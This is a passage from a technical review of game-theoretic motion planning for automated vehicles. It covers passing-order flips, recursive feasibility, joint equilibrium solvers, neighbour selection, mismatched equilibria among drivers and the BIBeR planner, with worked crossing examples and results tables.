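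The method was tested both on the potential function for all five cars and on a version in which the cars take turns. The turn-taking version averaged about 2.5 sweeps per replan. A second Newton step per turn reduced the mean error, but further steps barely helped. The cars needed more sweeps around the 20th replan, so the computation took longest roughly when the warm start was least accurate.

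Liu and Liu report that the errors stayed bounded in one simulated scenario, but they don't prove that this holds in general. Their model penalizes proximity but sets no hard minimum gap, so an inaccurate plan can bring two cars too close without violating any constraint. However, a large error doesn't always mean a bad plan. If the fast method and the global solver produce different passing orders, their controls differ greatly even if both solutions are equilibria.

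### Passing orders that flip

Replanning can reverse the passing order several times before either car reaches the crossing. Suppose car 1 prefers to cross at 5 seconds, while the estimate of car 2's preferred time fluctuates between 4.9 and 5.1. A planner that solves each game from scratch and minimises the total cost chooses crossing times of (4.05, 6.05) when the estimate is 5.1 and (5.95, 3.95) when it is 4.9. Car 1 would keep switching between speeding up and slowing down, although the estimate changes by only 0.2 seconds.

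A warm start prevents this. When the estimate falls to 4.9, neither car can gain by changing its plan alone from (4.05, 6.05), so iterated best response keeps car 1 first. But a warm start can also keep an order that has become poor. Car 2 would keep waiting until its preferred time fell below 4.05. At that point the total cost is 4.9, compared with 0.55 for the best plans in the other order.

A compromise is to compare both orders every cycle but switch only if the saving exceeds a margin. With the wavering estimate, switching would save about 0.4, so a margin of 0.5 would stop the flipping. The order must also become final once a car can no longer stop before the crossing.

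### Messages that arrive late

A delayed message does no harm if its sender has kept to the plan, because the receiver can work out where the sender is in that plan from a timestamp alone. Delay is dangerous when both cars change their plans before hearing from each other, as when they move from (4, 8) to (5, 6) and end up one second apart.

The cars can avoid this by dividing the spare gap. At (4, 8) they are two seconds further apart than necessary. If each may use only one of those seconds until the other confirms its new plan, the closest they can get is (5, 7), which is safe. Changing the passing order always requires confirmation first, because a car that moves ahead of the other uses more than its share of the spare gap.

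### Three different guarantees

A planner in traffic should provide a feasible plan now, another at the next replan, and eventual progress. These guarantees rest on different assumptions.

#### A feasible plan now

The first guarantee holds no matter how few iterations there is time for, as long as the starting profile is feasible, the cars change their plans one at a time, and each car knows the others' current plans.

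#### A feasible plan at the next step

Control engineers call the second guarantee recursive feasibility. Having a feasible plan now does not ensure that the car will have one later, because each plan covers only the next few seconds. Suppose a car at 10 m/s is 12.2 m from a stationary obstacle, can brake at 4 m/s² and plans two seconds ahead. With full braking it covers 12 m in those two seconds, so the plan is feasible. But the car is then still moving at 2 m/s and needs another 0.5 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle.

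A terminal condition, which restricts how a plan may end, closes this gap. The simplest one, used by Scheffe and colleagues, requires every plan to end at a standstill. Extending the old plans by one step in which no vehicle moves then gives the next loop a feasible start, and the same holds at every later replan.

The cars can also fall back on the old plans if a solver runs out of time or a message is missing. Extra space around each car can absorb small errors in following the plans, but the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

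The condition also limits speed, because a car must be able to stop within its planning horizon. With braking of 4 m/s² and a five-second horizon, the limit is 20 m/s. Liu and Liu use no terminal condition. Requiring a standstill at the end of their 2.4-second horizon, with their maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², would limit the cars to 12 m/s (43 km/h). On a motorway, the cars in each lane could instead end their plans at a common speed with the required gaps between them, then extend the plans at that speed for as long as the lane ahead was clear.

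#### Progress

Cars that never move satisfy both of these guarantees and can even be at an equilibrium. If two cars meet head-on in a single-lane street, neither can get through by changing its own plan alone, and reversing would only delay it. Standing still is then a best response for both, so further best-response updates do not lower the potential function.

A short horizon can also stop a car that has a clear way forward. Suppose pulling out around a parked van takes 3 units of effort and then saves 1 unit of lost time per second. A planner that counts only the next two seconds will wait, because pulling out saves only 2 units in that time. The same happens at every replan, so the car never moves. With a four-second horizon, it would pull out.

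Fixing a passing order ensures progress at a crossing if the first car always has a way through, its cost function makes going worthwhile, and the other cars keep out of its way. Once that car has cleared the crossing, the next car becomes first, and so on. Progress is no longer guaranteed if the order keeps changing or newcomers keep going ahead of a waiting car. The same is true if a car's fallback is to stop in the middle of the crossing, so a car should enter only when its plan reaches the far side. Being able to stop safely is not enough to ensure progress, as the deadlocks in Scheffe and colleagues' simulations showed.

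### Agreeing only on the next step

Fabiani and Grammatico describe two ways to use their highway game on the road. In the open-loop version, the cars agree on plans for the whole horizon and follow them to the end before planning again. With four steps of three seconds, they drive for 12 seconds without a correction. In the closed-loop version, they drive one step and replan.

To reduce communication, the closed-loop cars send each other only their next step. Each car estimates the rest of its neighbours' plans and treats these estimates as fixed. The cars then take turns as before and reach an ε-equilibrium of this restricted game.

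Fabiani and Grammatico prove that the cars' next steps are compatible. They do not guarantee this for later steps, which the cars only estimate, so the full plans may be infeasible if the estimates are wrong. Their proof also assumes recursive feasibility, meaning that the restricted game has a feasible profile at every replan. Adding a terminal condition would not be enough to guarantee this, because cars that know only one step of each other's plans cannot check that their final positions are compatible.

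Their second simulation compares the two versions. Car 1's goal is to join a platoon, and car 3's goal is to leave it and speed up. In both versions, car 3 changes lanes at the first step.

- In the closed-loop version, car 3 then accelerates. Car 1 accelerates too, and at the third step it moves into the space that car 3 has left.
- In the open-loop version, car 1 starts with a plan to slow down. Car 3 has to respect this plan over the full 12 seconds and drives more cautiously. Car 1 joins the back of the platoon at the fourth step, and only then does car 3 accelerate freely.

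The cars have the same goals in the open-loop and closed-loop versions, so the merges differ because of the assumptions made about the other cars. The closed-loop merge is three seconds earlier and looks better, but it relies on estimates that happened to suit the situation. In the open-loop version, the cautious starting plan affected the result, just as the starting times do at the crossing.

### Lane changes with one real car

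Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested an even shorter version of the loop. Each car solves its own problem once per cycle, using the latest plans it has received, and sends out the result. The cars don't wait for the plans to stop changing, so the sweeps of iterated best response are spread out over the drive.

The test took place on a two-lane road. Four cars started from rest in the right lane, 15 m apart, behind a vehicle that drove at no more than 5 m/s. The cars had different preferred speeds, between 8 and 17 m/s, and the experimenters varied which car had which speed. Car 1, at the back, had to travel 600 m. All the cars were simulated in the first round. In the second, car 1 was a real Mazda driving on a test track among virtual cars.

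The baseline was a planner of the same mixed-integer type that received no plans and had to predict its neighbours' motion. It assumed that a car speeding up or braking would continue to do so within limits, and that a car that had begun a lane change would complete it. For the car behind, it used a standard car-following model. It also kept a larger gap to allow for prediction errors. This is a stronger baseline than one that forecasts constant speeds.

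The table gives the reductions relative to the baseline, in percent. Negative numbers are increases.

| Preferred speeds of cars 1 to 4 (m/s) | Energy, simulated car 1 | Energy, simulated group | Travel time, simulated car 1 | Fuel, real car 1 | Travel time, real car 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 14, 11, 8 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 4.0 |
| 11, 14, 17, 8 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 14, 11, 17, 8 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 26.2 | 8.0 |
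| 17, 14, 8, 11 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | −12.2 (4.7 after retuning) | −3.9 (−0.4 after retuning) |

In simulation, sharing plans saved energy and time for both car 1 and the group in all four set-ups, though the group's travel time fell by less than 2% in three of them. The savings came from less braking. In the first set-up, for example, the Mazda got stuck behind the slow vehicle with the baseline planner but changed lanes in time with the plan-sharing one.

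The size of the savings is less certain. Each simulated figure is an average of only three runs, and in one of the three baseline runs of the first set-up, the car braked so hard that its cost rose sharply. The real car's fuel saving averages 11.2% with the original result of the fourth set-up and 15.5% with the retuned one. The second figure is higher because the researchers retuned the system after seeing a bad result.

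That bad result also shows a limit of the guarantees. The planner produced a feasible plan to change lanes at 15 m/s, but the controller that steers the Mazda couldn't carry it out quickly enough. The car was still partly in the old lane and had to brake for the car ahead.

#### What the theorem assumes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues support their method with a theorem that a car that knows its neighbours' optimal plans can reach a generalized Nash equilibrium by solving an ordinary single-car problem. This is close to the definition of an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the neighbours' optimal plans are already available, but obtaining them is the difficult part.

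On the road, a car receives plans that its neighbours computed in response to older plans, so the two cars at the crossing can still end up at (5, 6). This pair is not an equilibrium, even though each time belongs to one, 5 to (5, 7) and 6 to (4, 6).

The theorem also requires each best response to be unique. At the equilibrium (5.5, 3.5), car 1 sends car 2 its optimal plan, 5.5. Car 2 can respond equally well with 3.5 or 7.5, since each is two seconds from its preferred time. If it chooses 7.5, the result is not an equilibrium, because car 1 can then improve by crossing at 5.

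Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim convergence to an equilibrium for the cars' actual motion, which can differ from the shared plans. The experiment is good evidence that frequent messages and single best responses can work in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

#### Constraints that can give way

Their planner also softens the minimum gap with slack variables, which let the car violate the constraint by some amount but penalize the violation. This is useful in a real car because a measurement may place it 10 cm too close to its neighbour. A planner with a hard constraint may then find no plan, whereas one with slack finds a plan that restores the gap.

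However, a plan that satisfies the softened constraints may not be safe. Suppose car 1 crosses at 5 and car 2 may shorten the two-second gap at a penalty of 2 per second. Car 2's best crossing time is then 6.5, only 1.5 seconds after car 1. Car 2 keeps the full gap only if the penalty is at least 3, the value of its multiplier at (5, 7). A more urgent situation has a larger multiplier, so a penalty high enough in one scene may be too low in another.

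The planner of Bhattacharyya and colleagues surrounds each car with a rectangle and adds a safety margin in front and behind. A small slack in the collision constraints reduces this margin without letting the cars touch. But with slack, the proof that taking turns keeps every profile feasible applies only to the softened constraints, so the planner would need a separate check that the slack stays smaller than the margin.

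### Solving for all the cars at once

A joint solver combines the cars' optimality conditions into one system of equations instead of optimizing each car's plan in turn. At the crossing, with car 1 first and a common multiplier for the gap, solving this system leads directly to the normalized equilibrium, (4.25, 6.25). Real driving problems are nonlinear, so a joint solver has to approximate the equations and solve them repeatedly.

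#### Speed and scaling

Le Cleac'h and colleagues' program ALGAMES solves the equations with a version of Newton's method. They report average computing times for a five-second plan.

| Players | Ramp merge | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 ms | 50 ms |
| 3 | 89 ms | 116 ms |
| 4 | 860 ms | 509 ms |

In theory, the work per Newton step grows with the cube of the number of players, so going from three players to four should multiply it by about 2.4. The measured times grew by factors of 9.7 and 4.4, so the larger games probably also needed more steps.

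When warm-started and planning three seconds ahead for three players, ALGAMES replanned 66 to 69 times a second on average. The mean time per plan was about 15 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was around 70 milliseconds, so some plans took too long for a car that needs one every 50 milliseconds.

A sweep of iterated best response scales better with the number of cars than a joint step. If a Newton step for one car takes one unit of work, a joint step for four cars takes about 64, while one step for each of the four in turn takes 4. The number of sweeps needed is harder to predict. Le Cleac'h and colleagues object that iterated best response can require many rounds, each with several computationally demanding trajectory problems. Liu and Liu's results support this objection in one case. With the slow global solver, taking turns took much longer than minimising the potential for all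 five cars together, because every sweep required a separate global search for each car.

#### Reliability

ALGAMES solved 99.5% of 1,000 ramp merges with slightly different starting positions, speeds and headings. Its typical failures began with a poor first guess. The solver starts from paths in which all the cars roll on without steering or braking, so a fast car may pass straight through a slower one. The road edges can then prevent the solver from separating the two paths.

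Zhu and Borrelli's (2022) solver DG-SQP, presented in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, instead approximates the game at each iteration by one convex quadratic program for all the cars. It measures progress by how far the plans are from satisfying the optimality conditions and the constraints, rather than by the sum of the costs, which an equilibrium doesn't necessarily minimise. The solver may let this measure rise for a few iterations, which helps it leave points where it would otherwise get stuck.

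DG-SQP solved 99.3% of 1,000 similar ramp merges, in 0.46 seconds on average. It was slower than ALGAMES, and Zhu and Borrelli attribute the difference mainly to the programming language. They also compared DG-SQP with their own implementation of ALGAMES in simulated two-car races around a 90-degree bend. Both solved fewer cases as the planning horizon grew. With one-second plans, DG-SQP solved all 200 cases and ALGAMES solved 198. With 2.5-second plans, DG-SQP solved 172 and ALGAMES solved 142.

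DG-SQP provably converges if it starts close enough to a solution, but neither solver is guaranteed to converge from an arbitrary start. The result is also only a local equilibrium, where no car can gain by changing its own plan slightly. At the crossing, (7.5, 5.5) is a local equilibrium, although car 1 would do much better by going first.

A planner in a moving car may run out of time before it finishes. If a joint solver is stopped early, its planned paths may still collide, so it needs a fallback plan from elsewhere. Iterated best response, which plans for one car at a time, avoids this problem only if it solves each car's turn accurately, as the safety violations in Rabbani and colleagues' simulated race suggest.

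### Leaving distant cars out

Both approaches become faster if each car considers only a few others. Mai and colleagues, in their scheme of November 2025, count two agents as neighbours if they are closer than a threshold. The threshold must be at least

2 · v_max · Δt

where v_max is the maximum speed and Δt the length of a time step. Two agents that race towards each other can't close a larger distance in one step. For drones with a top speed of 5 m/s and steps of 0.2 seconds, the minimum is 2 m.

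In the simulations, an agent had 0.67 neighbours on average when there were three agents and 5.5 when there were 15. Considering only neighbours cut the number of pairs by a factor of two to three compared with a game among all agents.

The formula rules out a collision only within one time step, so Mai and colleagues update the neighbours at every planning step from the latest predicted paths. A car that used only current distances would need a much larger threshold. Two cars driving towards each other at 15 m/s each close 6 m in 0.2 seconds, and each needs another 28 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so they must treat each other as neighbours while they are still about 62 m apart.

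To allow for disturbances such as wind, Mai and colleagues also calculate each agent's forward reachable set, the region in which it could be at a given time. They approximate this region by an ellipsoid and penalize plans in which two ellipsoids overlap. In their simulations with 3 to 15 drones, this prevented collisions at every noise level they tried. But the penalty does not rule out an overlap, and collisions occurred when its weight was 1 or 5. With weights of 10 and 15, there were none in 50 runs each.

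Another test used three small wheeled robots at a model intersection. The robots planned each step in less than 0.2 seconds and stayed at least 0.4 m apart, above the collision threshold of 0.3 m. Adding a fourth robot too far away to interact did not change the result. This confirms that the scheme can ignore an irrelevant neighbour, but the test did not include a neighbour that suddenly became relevant.

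#### Which neighbours to keep

A distance threshold has the advantage of being mutual. If car 1 counts car 2 as a neighbour, car 2 also counts car 1. This can fail if each car keeps only its nearest neighbour. Suppose three cars are at 0, 10 and 15 m along a road. The first car's nearest neighbour is the second, but the second car's is the third. The first then plans around the second, but the second ignores the first. The proximity costs are no longer symmetric, so the usual potential function does not apply.

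In *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning*, Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) simulated robots that each solved a game with only one to four others, so the robots' games could be mismatched. Each robot used ALGAMES and chose which others to include every time it replanned. In a group of nine, including three others kept the robots about as far apart as including all nine robots in the game.

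They also compared ways of choosing. The nearest robot isn't always the most dangerous, so one method ranks the others by a barrier function, which combines distance and speed:

f = ḣ + κh, where h = d² − R²

Here d is the distance between two robots, R the distance they must keep, ḣ the rate at which h changes, and κ a positive constant. A lower value of f means a more urgent neighbour. With R = 5 m and κ = 1 per second, a car driving alongside at the same speed, 10 m away, has f = 75. A car 20 m away that approaches head-on at 15 m/s has f = −600 + 375 = −225. The second car is little more than a second away, and the barrier function ranks it as more urgent, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule would select the first.

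In a crowd of 25 robots, choosing the nearest robots worked poorly even when the game included four others, and barrier functions worked best. With simulated drones, the simple version above did worse than the nearest-neighbour rule. A version that also includes acceleration did best when the game had at least two other players.

These robots moved freely in all directions. Chahine and colleagues consider the nearest-neighbour rule reasonable for road traffic, where lanes and driving rules usually make the closest cars the most important ones. A crossing is a likely exception, because the most important car may still be far away on the other road while a closer car, waiting in the next lane, poses no danger.

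## When other drivers do not play the assumed game

A lone automated car among human drivers calculates everyone's plans itself, but nothing makes the other drivers carry out theirs.

### Two correct computations that collide

Suppose both cars at the crossing do this without communicating, and both know all the costs exactly. Car 1 finds the equilibrium (5, 7) and crosses at 5. Car 2 finds (7, 5), where car 1 waits, and also crosses at 5. The cars collide even though each correctly computed an equilibrium of the same game. If each car instead expects the other to go first, both wait until 7 and conflict again.

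Agreeing on the passing order is not enough either, because each order has many equilibria.

| Car 1 assumes | Car 2 assumes | Actual times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | (7, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 s |
| (7, 5) | (5, 7) | (7, 7) | 0 s |
| (5, 7) | (3.5, 5.5) | (5, 5.5) | 0.5 s |
| (3.5, 5.5) | (5, 7) | (3.5, 7) | 3.5 s |

When the gap is half a second, both cars plan for car 1 to go first, but each uses the equilibrium in which the other gives up the whole 1.5 seconds.

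Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, simulated robots that followed trajectories from different equilibria. In most cases, the robots collided. When every robot instead replanned at each step and chose the equilibrium that was best for itself, they still collided in almost all scenarios, though the paper gives no exact counts. The exceptions had simple geometry, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack. Replanning doesn't help if each robot keeps choosing a plan in which the other gives way.

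Like Khayyat and colleagues, Engle and colleagues propose that all robots select the equilibrium that minimises one common objective. This rule works well for a fleet with shared software and data, but a human driver has not agreed to any objective.

Mismatches also occur outside traffic. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a chase in which the evader turns right at a boundary in the pursuer's solution but left in its own.

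### Other ways to be wrong about a driver

Players may not be solving the same game. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) studies players who each assume their own version of the game. It points out that their combined actions need not form an equilibrium and can leave them worse off than they predicted. A planner may have the wrong costs for another driver. The other driver may not be minimising any cost, perhaps because he hasn't seen the planner's car. Or he may react during the manoeuvre, although the model fixes whole plans in advance. These errors need different remedies. For example, better cost estimates would not prevent the collision at (5, 5), where both cars already plan with the exact costs.

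#### Wrong costs

Evens and colleagues isolated the effect of wrong costs in a simulated merge. An automated car had to move into a gap between two cars in the next lane before it reached a stationary vehicle. The driver behind the gap wanted to stay close to the car in front. A stubborn driver gave this aim a weight of 10, while a courteous driver gave it 0.02. The table gives the value of the potential function over the whole drive, where lower is better.

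| Actual driver | Planner's belief | Fixed belief | Belief updated while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | Courteous | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Courteous | Stubborn | 74.6 | 36.0 |
| Stubborn | Courteous | 125.5 | 44.5 |
| Stubborn | Stubborn | 44.1 | 44.1 |

A planner that mistook a courteous driver for a stubborn one missed the gap, slowed down and merged behind him, which wasted time but was safe. When the planner mistook a stubborn driver for a courteous one, the car moved into space that the driver did not leave open, and violated the collision constraint.

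The planner updates its estimate of the driver's weights by finding weights that make the driver's latest action nearly optimal, with a penalty for changing the previous estimate too much. This reduced the largest constraint violation from 3.667 to 0.009, within the solver's tolerance of 0.01. The estimates did not converge to the true weights, but they explained the driver's behaviour well enough to plan around him.

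The simulated driver's behaviour was easy to learn because he knew the automated car's costs and minimised a cost of exactly the form the planner assumed. The planner also had time to observe him, which it needed because its first plan was as wrong as before.

#### Drivers who depart from their plans

A safety margin can absorb small departures from the assumed behavior, whatever their cause. In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (2026), which uses aircraft as its example, each agent evaluates its distance to the others as if an adversary could alter their controls to bring them closer. A budget limits these changes, and a budget of zero gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

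At the crossing, we can represent the budget as r, the number of seconds by which car 2 might shift its crossing time. Car 1 then plans for a gap of 2 + r. If it expects car 2 at 7, it must cross at 4.5 to protect against a half-second shift, at a cost of 0.25. But if car 2 might take the other passing order and cross at 5, r must be 2, and car 1 must cross at 3, at a cost of 4. A margin is therefore a reasonable way to handle imprecise driving, but using one to guard against a wrong passing order raises car 1's cost much more.

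#### Drivers who react

Suppose car 2 intends to cross at 5. If car 1 treats this plan as fixed, it must cross by 3 or wait until 7. But car 2's driver may slow down on seeing car 1 coming, and if car 1 is certain to cross at 5, car 2's best reply is to wait until 7. A model with fixed plans leaves out this influence, but including it is riskier, because the cars collide if car 1 crosses at 5 and car 2's driver doesn't react.

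Game theorists call these open-loop and feedback games. In a feedback game, each player chooses a policy, a rule that gives its action in every situation that might arise. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, describe a feedback game as a series of nested equilibrium problems, one per time step, which makes it harder to solve. Their prototype took between 2 and 3.5 seconds for most of its traffic examples, and 19 and 31 seconds for the two hardest. They believe an efficient program could solve the game in half a second.

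Frequent replanning is a partial substitute. It lets the car respond to what the driver has actually done, but each new plan still ignores how he might react to it.

### BIBeR: trusting the game only as far as it predicts well

Distelzweig and colleagues call their December 2025 planner BIBeR, for Bayesian Iterative Best Response. It combines a learned forecast with a game and checks, while driving, which of them predicts the other drivers better. It works as follows:

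1. A neural network called LAformer forecasts five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle, with a probability for each. It forecasts every vehicle separately.
2. A rule-based planner called SPDM generates 128 candidate trajectories for the automated car, in its own lane and the neighbouring ones, at several speeds. All trajectories last four seconds.
3. BIBeR checks every pair of trajectories for collisions and near misses. It does this only once, because the trajectories themselves never change.
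4. The vehicles take turns, starting with the automated car. On a vehicle's turn, BIBeR calculates a reward R for each of its trajectories and updates the trajectory's weight: w ← w · exp(c · R).
5. After ten iterations, the car chooses its trajectory with the highest probability, which is the weight times the initial probability. It replans a tenth of a second later.

A trajectory loses reward if it conflicts with highly weighted trajectories. The automated car's own trajectories also earn reward for progress and comfort. Collisions are penalised but not forbidden, and the penalty setting is 1.5 both for colliding and for coming too close. A colliding trajectory can therefore be selected if the alternatives score worse. Because the number of iterations is fixed, the method does not check at the end whether the result is an ε-equilibrium. However, Distelzweig and colleagues found that the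 probabilities concentrated on particular trajectories instead of switching back and forth.

#### What the confidence does

The number c in BIBeR's update represents confidence that the game describes a particular driver. Suppose the automated car wants to merge, and LAformer predicts a 90% chance that the driver behind the gap will hold his speed and a 10% chance that he will brake. If braking gives him 1.5 more reward because it avoids the conflict, each iteration with c = 1 multiplies the odds of braking by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Two iterations change the odds from 9 to 1 against braking to about 2 to 1 in favour. With c = 0.1, the odds are still about 2 to 1 against braking after ten iterations.

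This brake is needed because BIBeR calculates progress and comfort only for the automated car. In the model, the other drivers gain nothing by getting ahead, so the updates favour trajectories on which they keep clear of the automated car.

BIBeR sets c by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Let L_game be the likelihood of the driver's observed position according to the game, and L_forecast its likelihood according to LAformer alone. Then

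c_new = c · L_game / (c · L_game + (1 − c) · L_forecast)

For instance, suppose the game predicts that a braking driver will have covered 9.6 m, LAformer predicts 10 m, and the driver has actually covered 9.9 m. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, confidence in the game's prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.27, and a second such observation lowers it to 0.12. The car then relies mostly on LAformer's original forecast and drives more cautiously.

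#### Where the 11% gain comes from

The 11% gain is BIBeR's lead over SPDM's own constant-speed ranking in the 30 simulated lane-change scenarios. Safety margins changed most. One test requires the time to a collision, at current speeds and headings, to stay above 0.95 seconds. BIBeR passed it in 26 scenarios, up from 20 for SPDM. But BIBeR had fewer comfortable drives, 22 compared with 28, and made slightly less progress on average.

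Four of the 30 scenarios still failed the time-to-collision test, and the collision score was short of perfect by the equivalent of one scenario, compared with two for SPDM.

The gain also depends on how the other cars behave. The next table compares simulated traffic made up of rule-based cars, which follow their lane and adjust their speed to the car in front, with traffic made up of learned cars, which imitate recorded human driving. The routine scenarios are a standard set of 1,118. BIBeR-CV is a variant that first filters the car's candidates using constant-speed forecasts, and PDM-Closed is SPDM's predecessor, which can't change lanes.

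| Planner | Lane changes, rule-based traffic | Lane changes, learned traffic | Routine, rule-based traffic | Routine, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| SPDM | 84.1 | 63.4 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| BIBeR | 81.2 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 87.4 |
| BIBeR-CV | 84.5 | 66.0 | 92.8 | 89.6 |

BIBeR beat SPDM at lane changes only when a learned model controlled the simulated traffic. LAformer was trained on human driving, so it predicts rule-based cars poorly, and the game then starts from the wrong candidate trajectories. The learned traffic is more realistic, but it is still a simulation, and how real drivers would respond to the planner is unknown.

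#### What happens without each part

The score on a set of average driving scenarios was 61.9 with no iterations, 89.9 with one and 90.9 with ten. The large gain from the first iteration is not strong evidence for the game, because before it all of the car's candidates have equal weight, so the planner has not yet taken progress into account. SPDM, which ranks the same kind of candidates without a game, is the fairer comparison. The scores do show that one or two iterations are almost as good as ten. Using fewer would save time, which matters because the computation took 257 milliseconds with ten iterations and a car that replans ten times a second has only 100. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a faster programming language to bring the computation within that limit.

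When the automated car took its turn last, it adapted to the other drivers instead of planning as if they would adapt to it, and its score dropped significantly. Part of BIBeR's advantage therefore comes from assuming that others will make room.

Replacing LAformer with a network that predicts all vehicles jointly lowered the score on the routine scenarios from 89.8 to 81.9. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes how the interaction is resolved, so the game can't produce a different outcome. Using the confidence c improved the time-to-collision score, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other measures.

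### Keeping several hypotheses

BIBeR's confidence indicates whether the game fits a driver, but not which equilibrium the driver has in mind. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, infer the equilibrium from people's movements. Their planner starts a local solver from many random sets of initial strategies, so that different runs end at different equilibria. After each observation, it updates all these solutions and gives more weight to those that predicted the latest movements well. The robot plays its part in the most probable equilibrium. It does not average the equilibria, because averaging (5, 7) and (7, 5) would give (6, 6), a collision.

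With two players crossing paths, the method found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each passing order. With three players, it found eight: one for each of the six passing orders, and two in which everyone moves around a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise. In 100 simulations with three players, all three had lower costs when the robot inferred the equilibrium than when it picked one at random and kept to it.

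That is a weak baseline, and the simulated people were unusually cooperative, since they always agreed on an equilibrium among themselves and followed it. The planner also can't recognise an equilibrium that none of its random starts has reached. Updating one solution took about 2 milliseconds with three players, but a whole planning step with five players took 3.2 seconds on average.

#### Delaying the choice

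Following the most probable equilibrium is risky when the evidence is still balanced. Suppose car 1 thinks that car 2 is equally likely to cross at 5 or at 7. The best single time that is safe in both cases is 3, which has a cost of 4. If car 1 can instead keep both options open until car 2's intention is clear, it can cross at 5 if car 2 waits until 7, and at 7 if car 2 crosses at 5. The cost is then 0 or 4, for an average of 2.

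Planners that work this way solve a contingency game. The car's plan has one branch for each hypothesis, and all branches share the same controls until the time when the car expects to know which hypothesis is true. The planner minimises the average cost over the branches, weighted by their probabilities.

*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch several times, because one driver's intention may become clear before another's. In 100 simulated encounters between three agents, the success rate was 94%, compared with 66% when the plan had a single branching time. In the encounters where both methods succeeded, branching several times lowered the cost by 15%.

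The number of hypotheses multiplies with every driver, so three drivers with two possible intentions each give eight hypotheses. Lechardoy and colleagues solve the cases in parallel and make the shared parts agree step by step, which cut the average computing time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds. The planner still has to estimate in advance when each intention will become clear, because branching too early commits the car before it has enough information.

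#### Sharing responsibility by probability

Laine and colleagues put all the hypotheses into one game by creating a copy of the other driver for each. Only the copies have to obey the collision constraint, but the automated car multiplies each copy's cost by the odds p/(1 − p) of that hypothesis and adds the result to its own cost. Because this is a feedback game, the car accounts for how the copies will react.

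At the crossing, let p be the probability that a driver who wants to cross at 5.5 is approaching. If car 1 goes first, such a driver will follow two seconds later, so car 1 minimises

(t₁ − 5)² + p/(1 − p) · (t₁ − 3.5)²

The solution is t₁ = 5 − 1.5p. When p is near 1, the driver almost certainly exists, and car 1 crosses near t₁ = 3.5 and he doesn't have to wait. When p is near 0, he almost certainly doesn't exist, so car 1 crosses near t₁ = 5 and he must keep the gap himself if he is there after all.

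The weakness is that a driver considered improbable may exist and fail to react. Laine and colleagues acknowledge that it is risky to leave collision avoidance to other drivers. They also found a problem when it was nearly certain both that a fast car was approaching from behind and that another car would cut in ahead. The automated car chose a compromise speed, although it should have prioritized avoiding the car ahead. They suggest lowering p for the fast car, but p is then no longer a probability.

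### Estimating how much a driver cares about others

Drivers also differ in how much they will give up for someone else. Psychologists describe this with social value orientation, an angle θ that sets the weights on one's own reward and another person's. A driver with angle θ maximises

cos θ · (own reward) + sin θ · (other's reward)

At 0° the driver counts only their own reward, at 45° they count both rewards equally, and at 90° they count only the other person's. In *Semi-Cooperative Control for Autonomous Emergency Vehicles*, Buckman, Schwarting and colleagues use these angles to plan an ambulance's route through traffic. They build on earlier work that calculated drivers' angles from their past trajectories and used them to predict motorway driving.

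Buckman and colleagues prove that when cars interact only through constraints, the angle has no effect on ordinary iterated best response, because each car plans its turn with the other car's plan held fixed. Such a model therefore can't be used to estimate the angle, since egoistic and considerate drivers behave identically in it.

Their remedy is for each driver, in the early rounds, to choose plans for itself and up to two vehicles behind it as if it controlled them all, then keep only its own plan. With θ = 45°, car 1 would find that the times (4.25, 6.25) are best for the two cars together and choose 4.25. Car 2 would respond with 6.25, and an ordinary final round would leave both times unchanged.

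In simulations with 30 other drivers on a busy two-lane road, the ambulance covered an average of 473 m in 38 seconds when everyone was egoistic and 506 m when the drivers' angle towards it was 45°. Egoistic drivers sometimes blocked both lanes. In light traffic, their attitude made no difference.

The planner knew every driver's angle in these tests, but a wrong estimate of that angle can be dangerous. If car 2 expects a considerate car 1 and plans to cross at 6.25 seconds, but car 1 is egoistic and crosses at 5 seconds, the gap is only 1.25 seconds. Buckman and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety in such cases.

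### The case for simple forecasts

A planner that forecasts the other drivers' motion before it plans does not need to know anyone's objectives or choose an equilibrium. On an ordinary stretch of road, the other drivers' plans hardly depend on what the automated car does, so treating them as fixed loses little. In the routine scenarios with learned traffic, PDM-Closed did better than BIBeR and much better than GameFormer, a neural planner with a game-theoretic structure, which scored 78.1.

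Crude forecasts can be accurate over short times. Distelzweig and colleagues found that assuming constant speed gave smaller errors than LAformer over the next tenth of a second in every kind of traffic they tested. The simulated car replans after that interval.

Simple planners can also partly account for how drivers react. When SPDM generates lane changes, it considers the vehicle ahead in the new lane but not those behind, because the vehicles behind can respond to the merging car. Without this rule, almost no lane changes would be available in dense traffic.

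BIBeR-CV scored at least as well as SPDM in all four columns of the table, which suggests that simple forecasts and games can work together. But its filter removed more than half of BIBeR's gain in lane changes with learned traffic.

### Evidence from real vehicles

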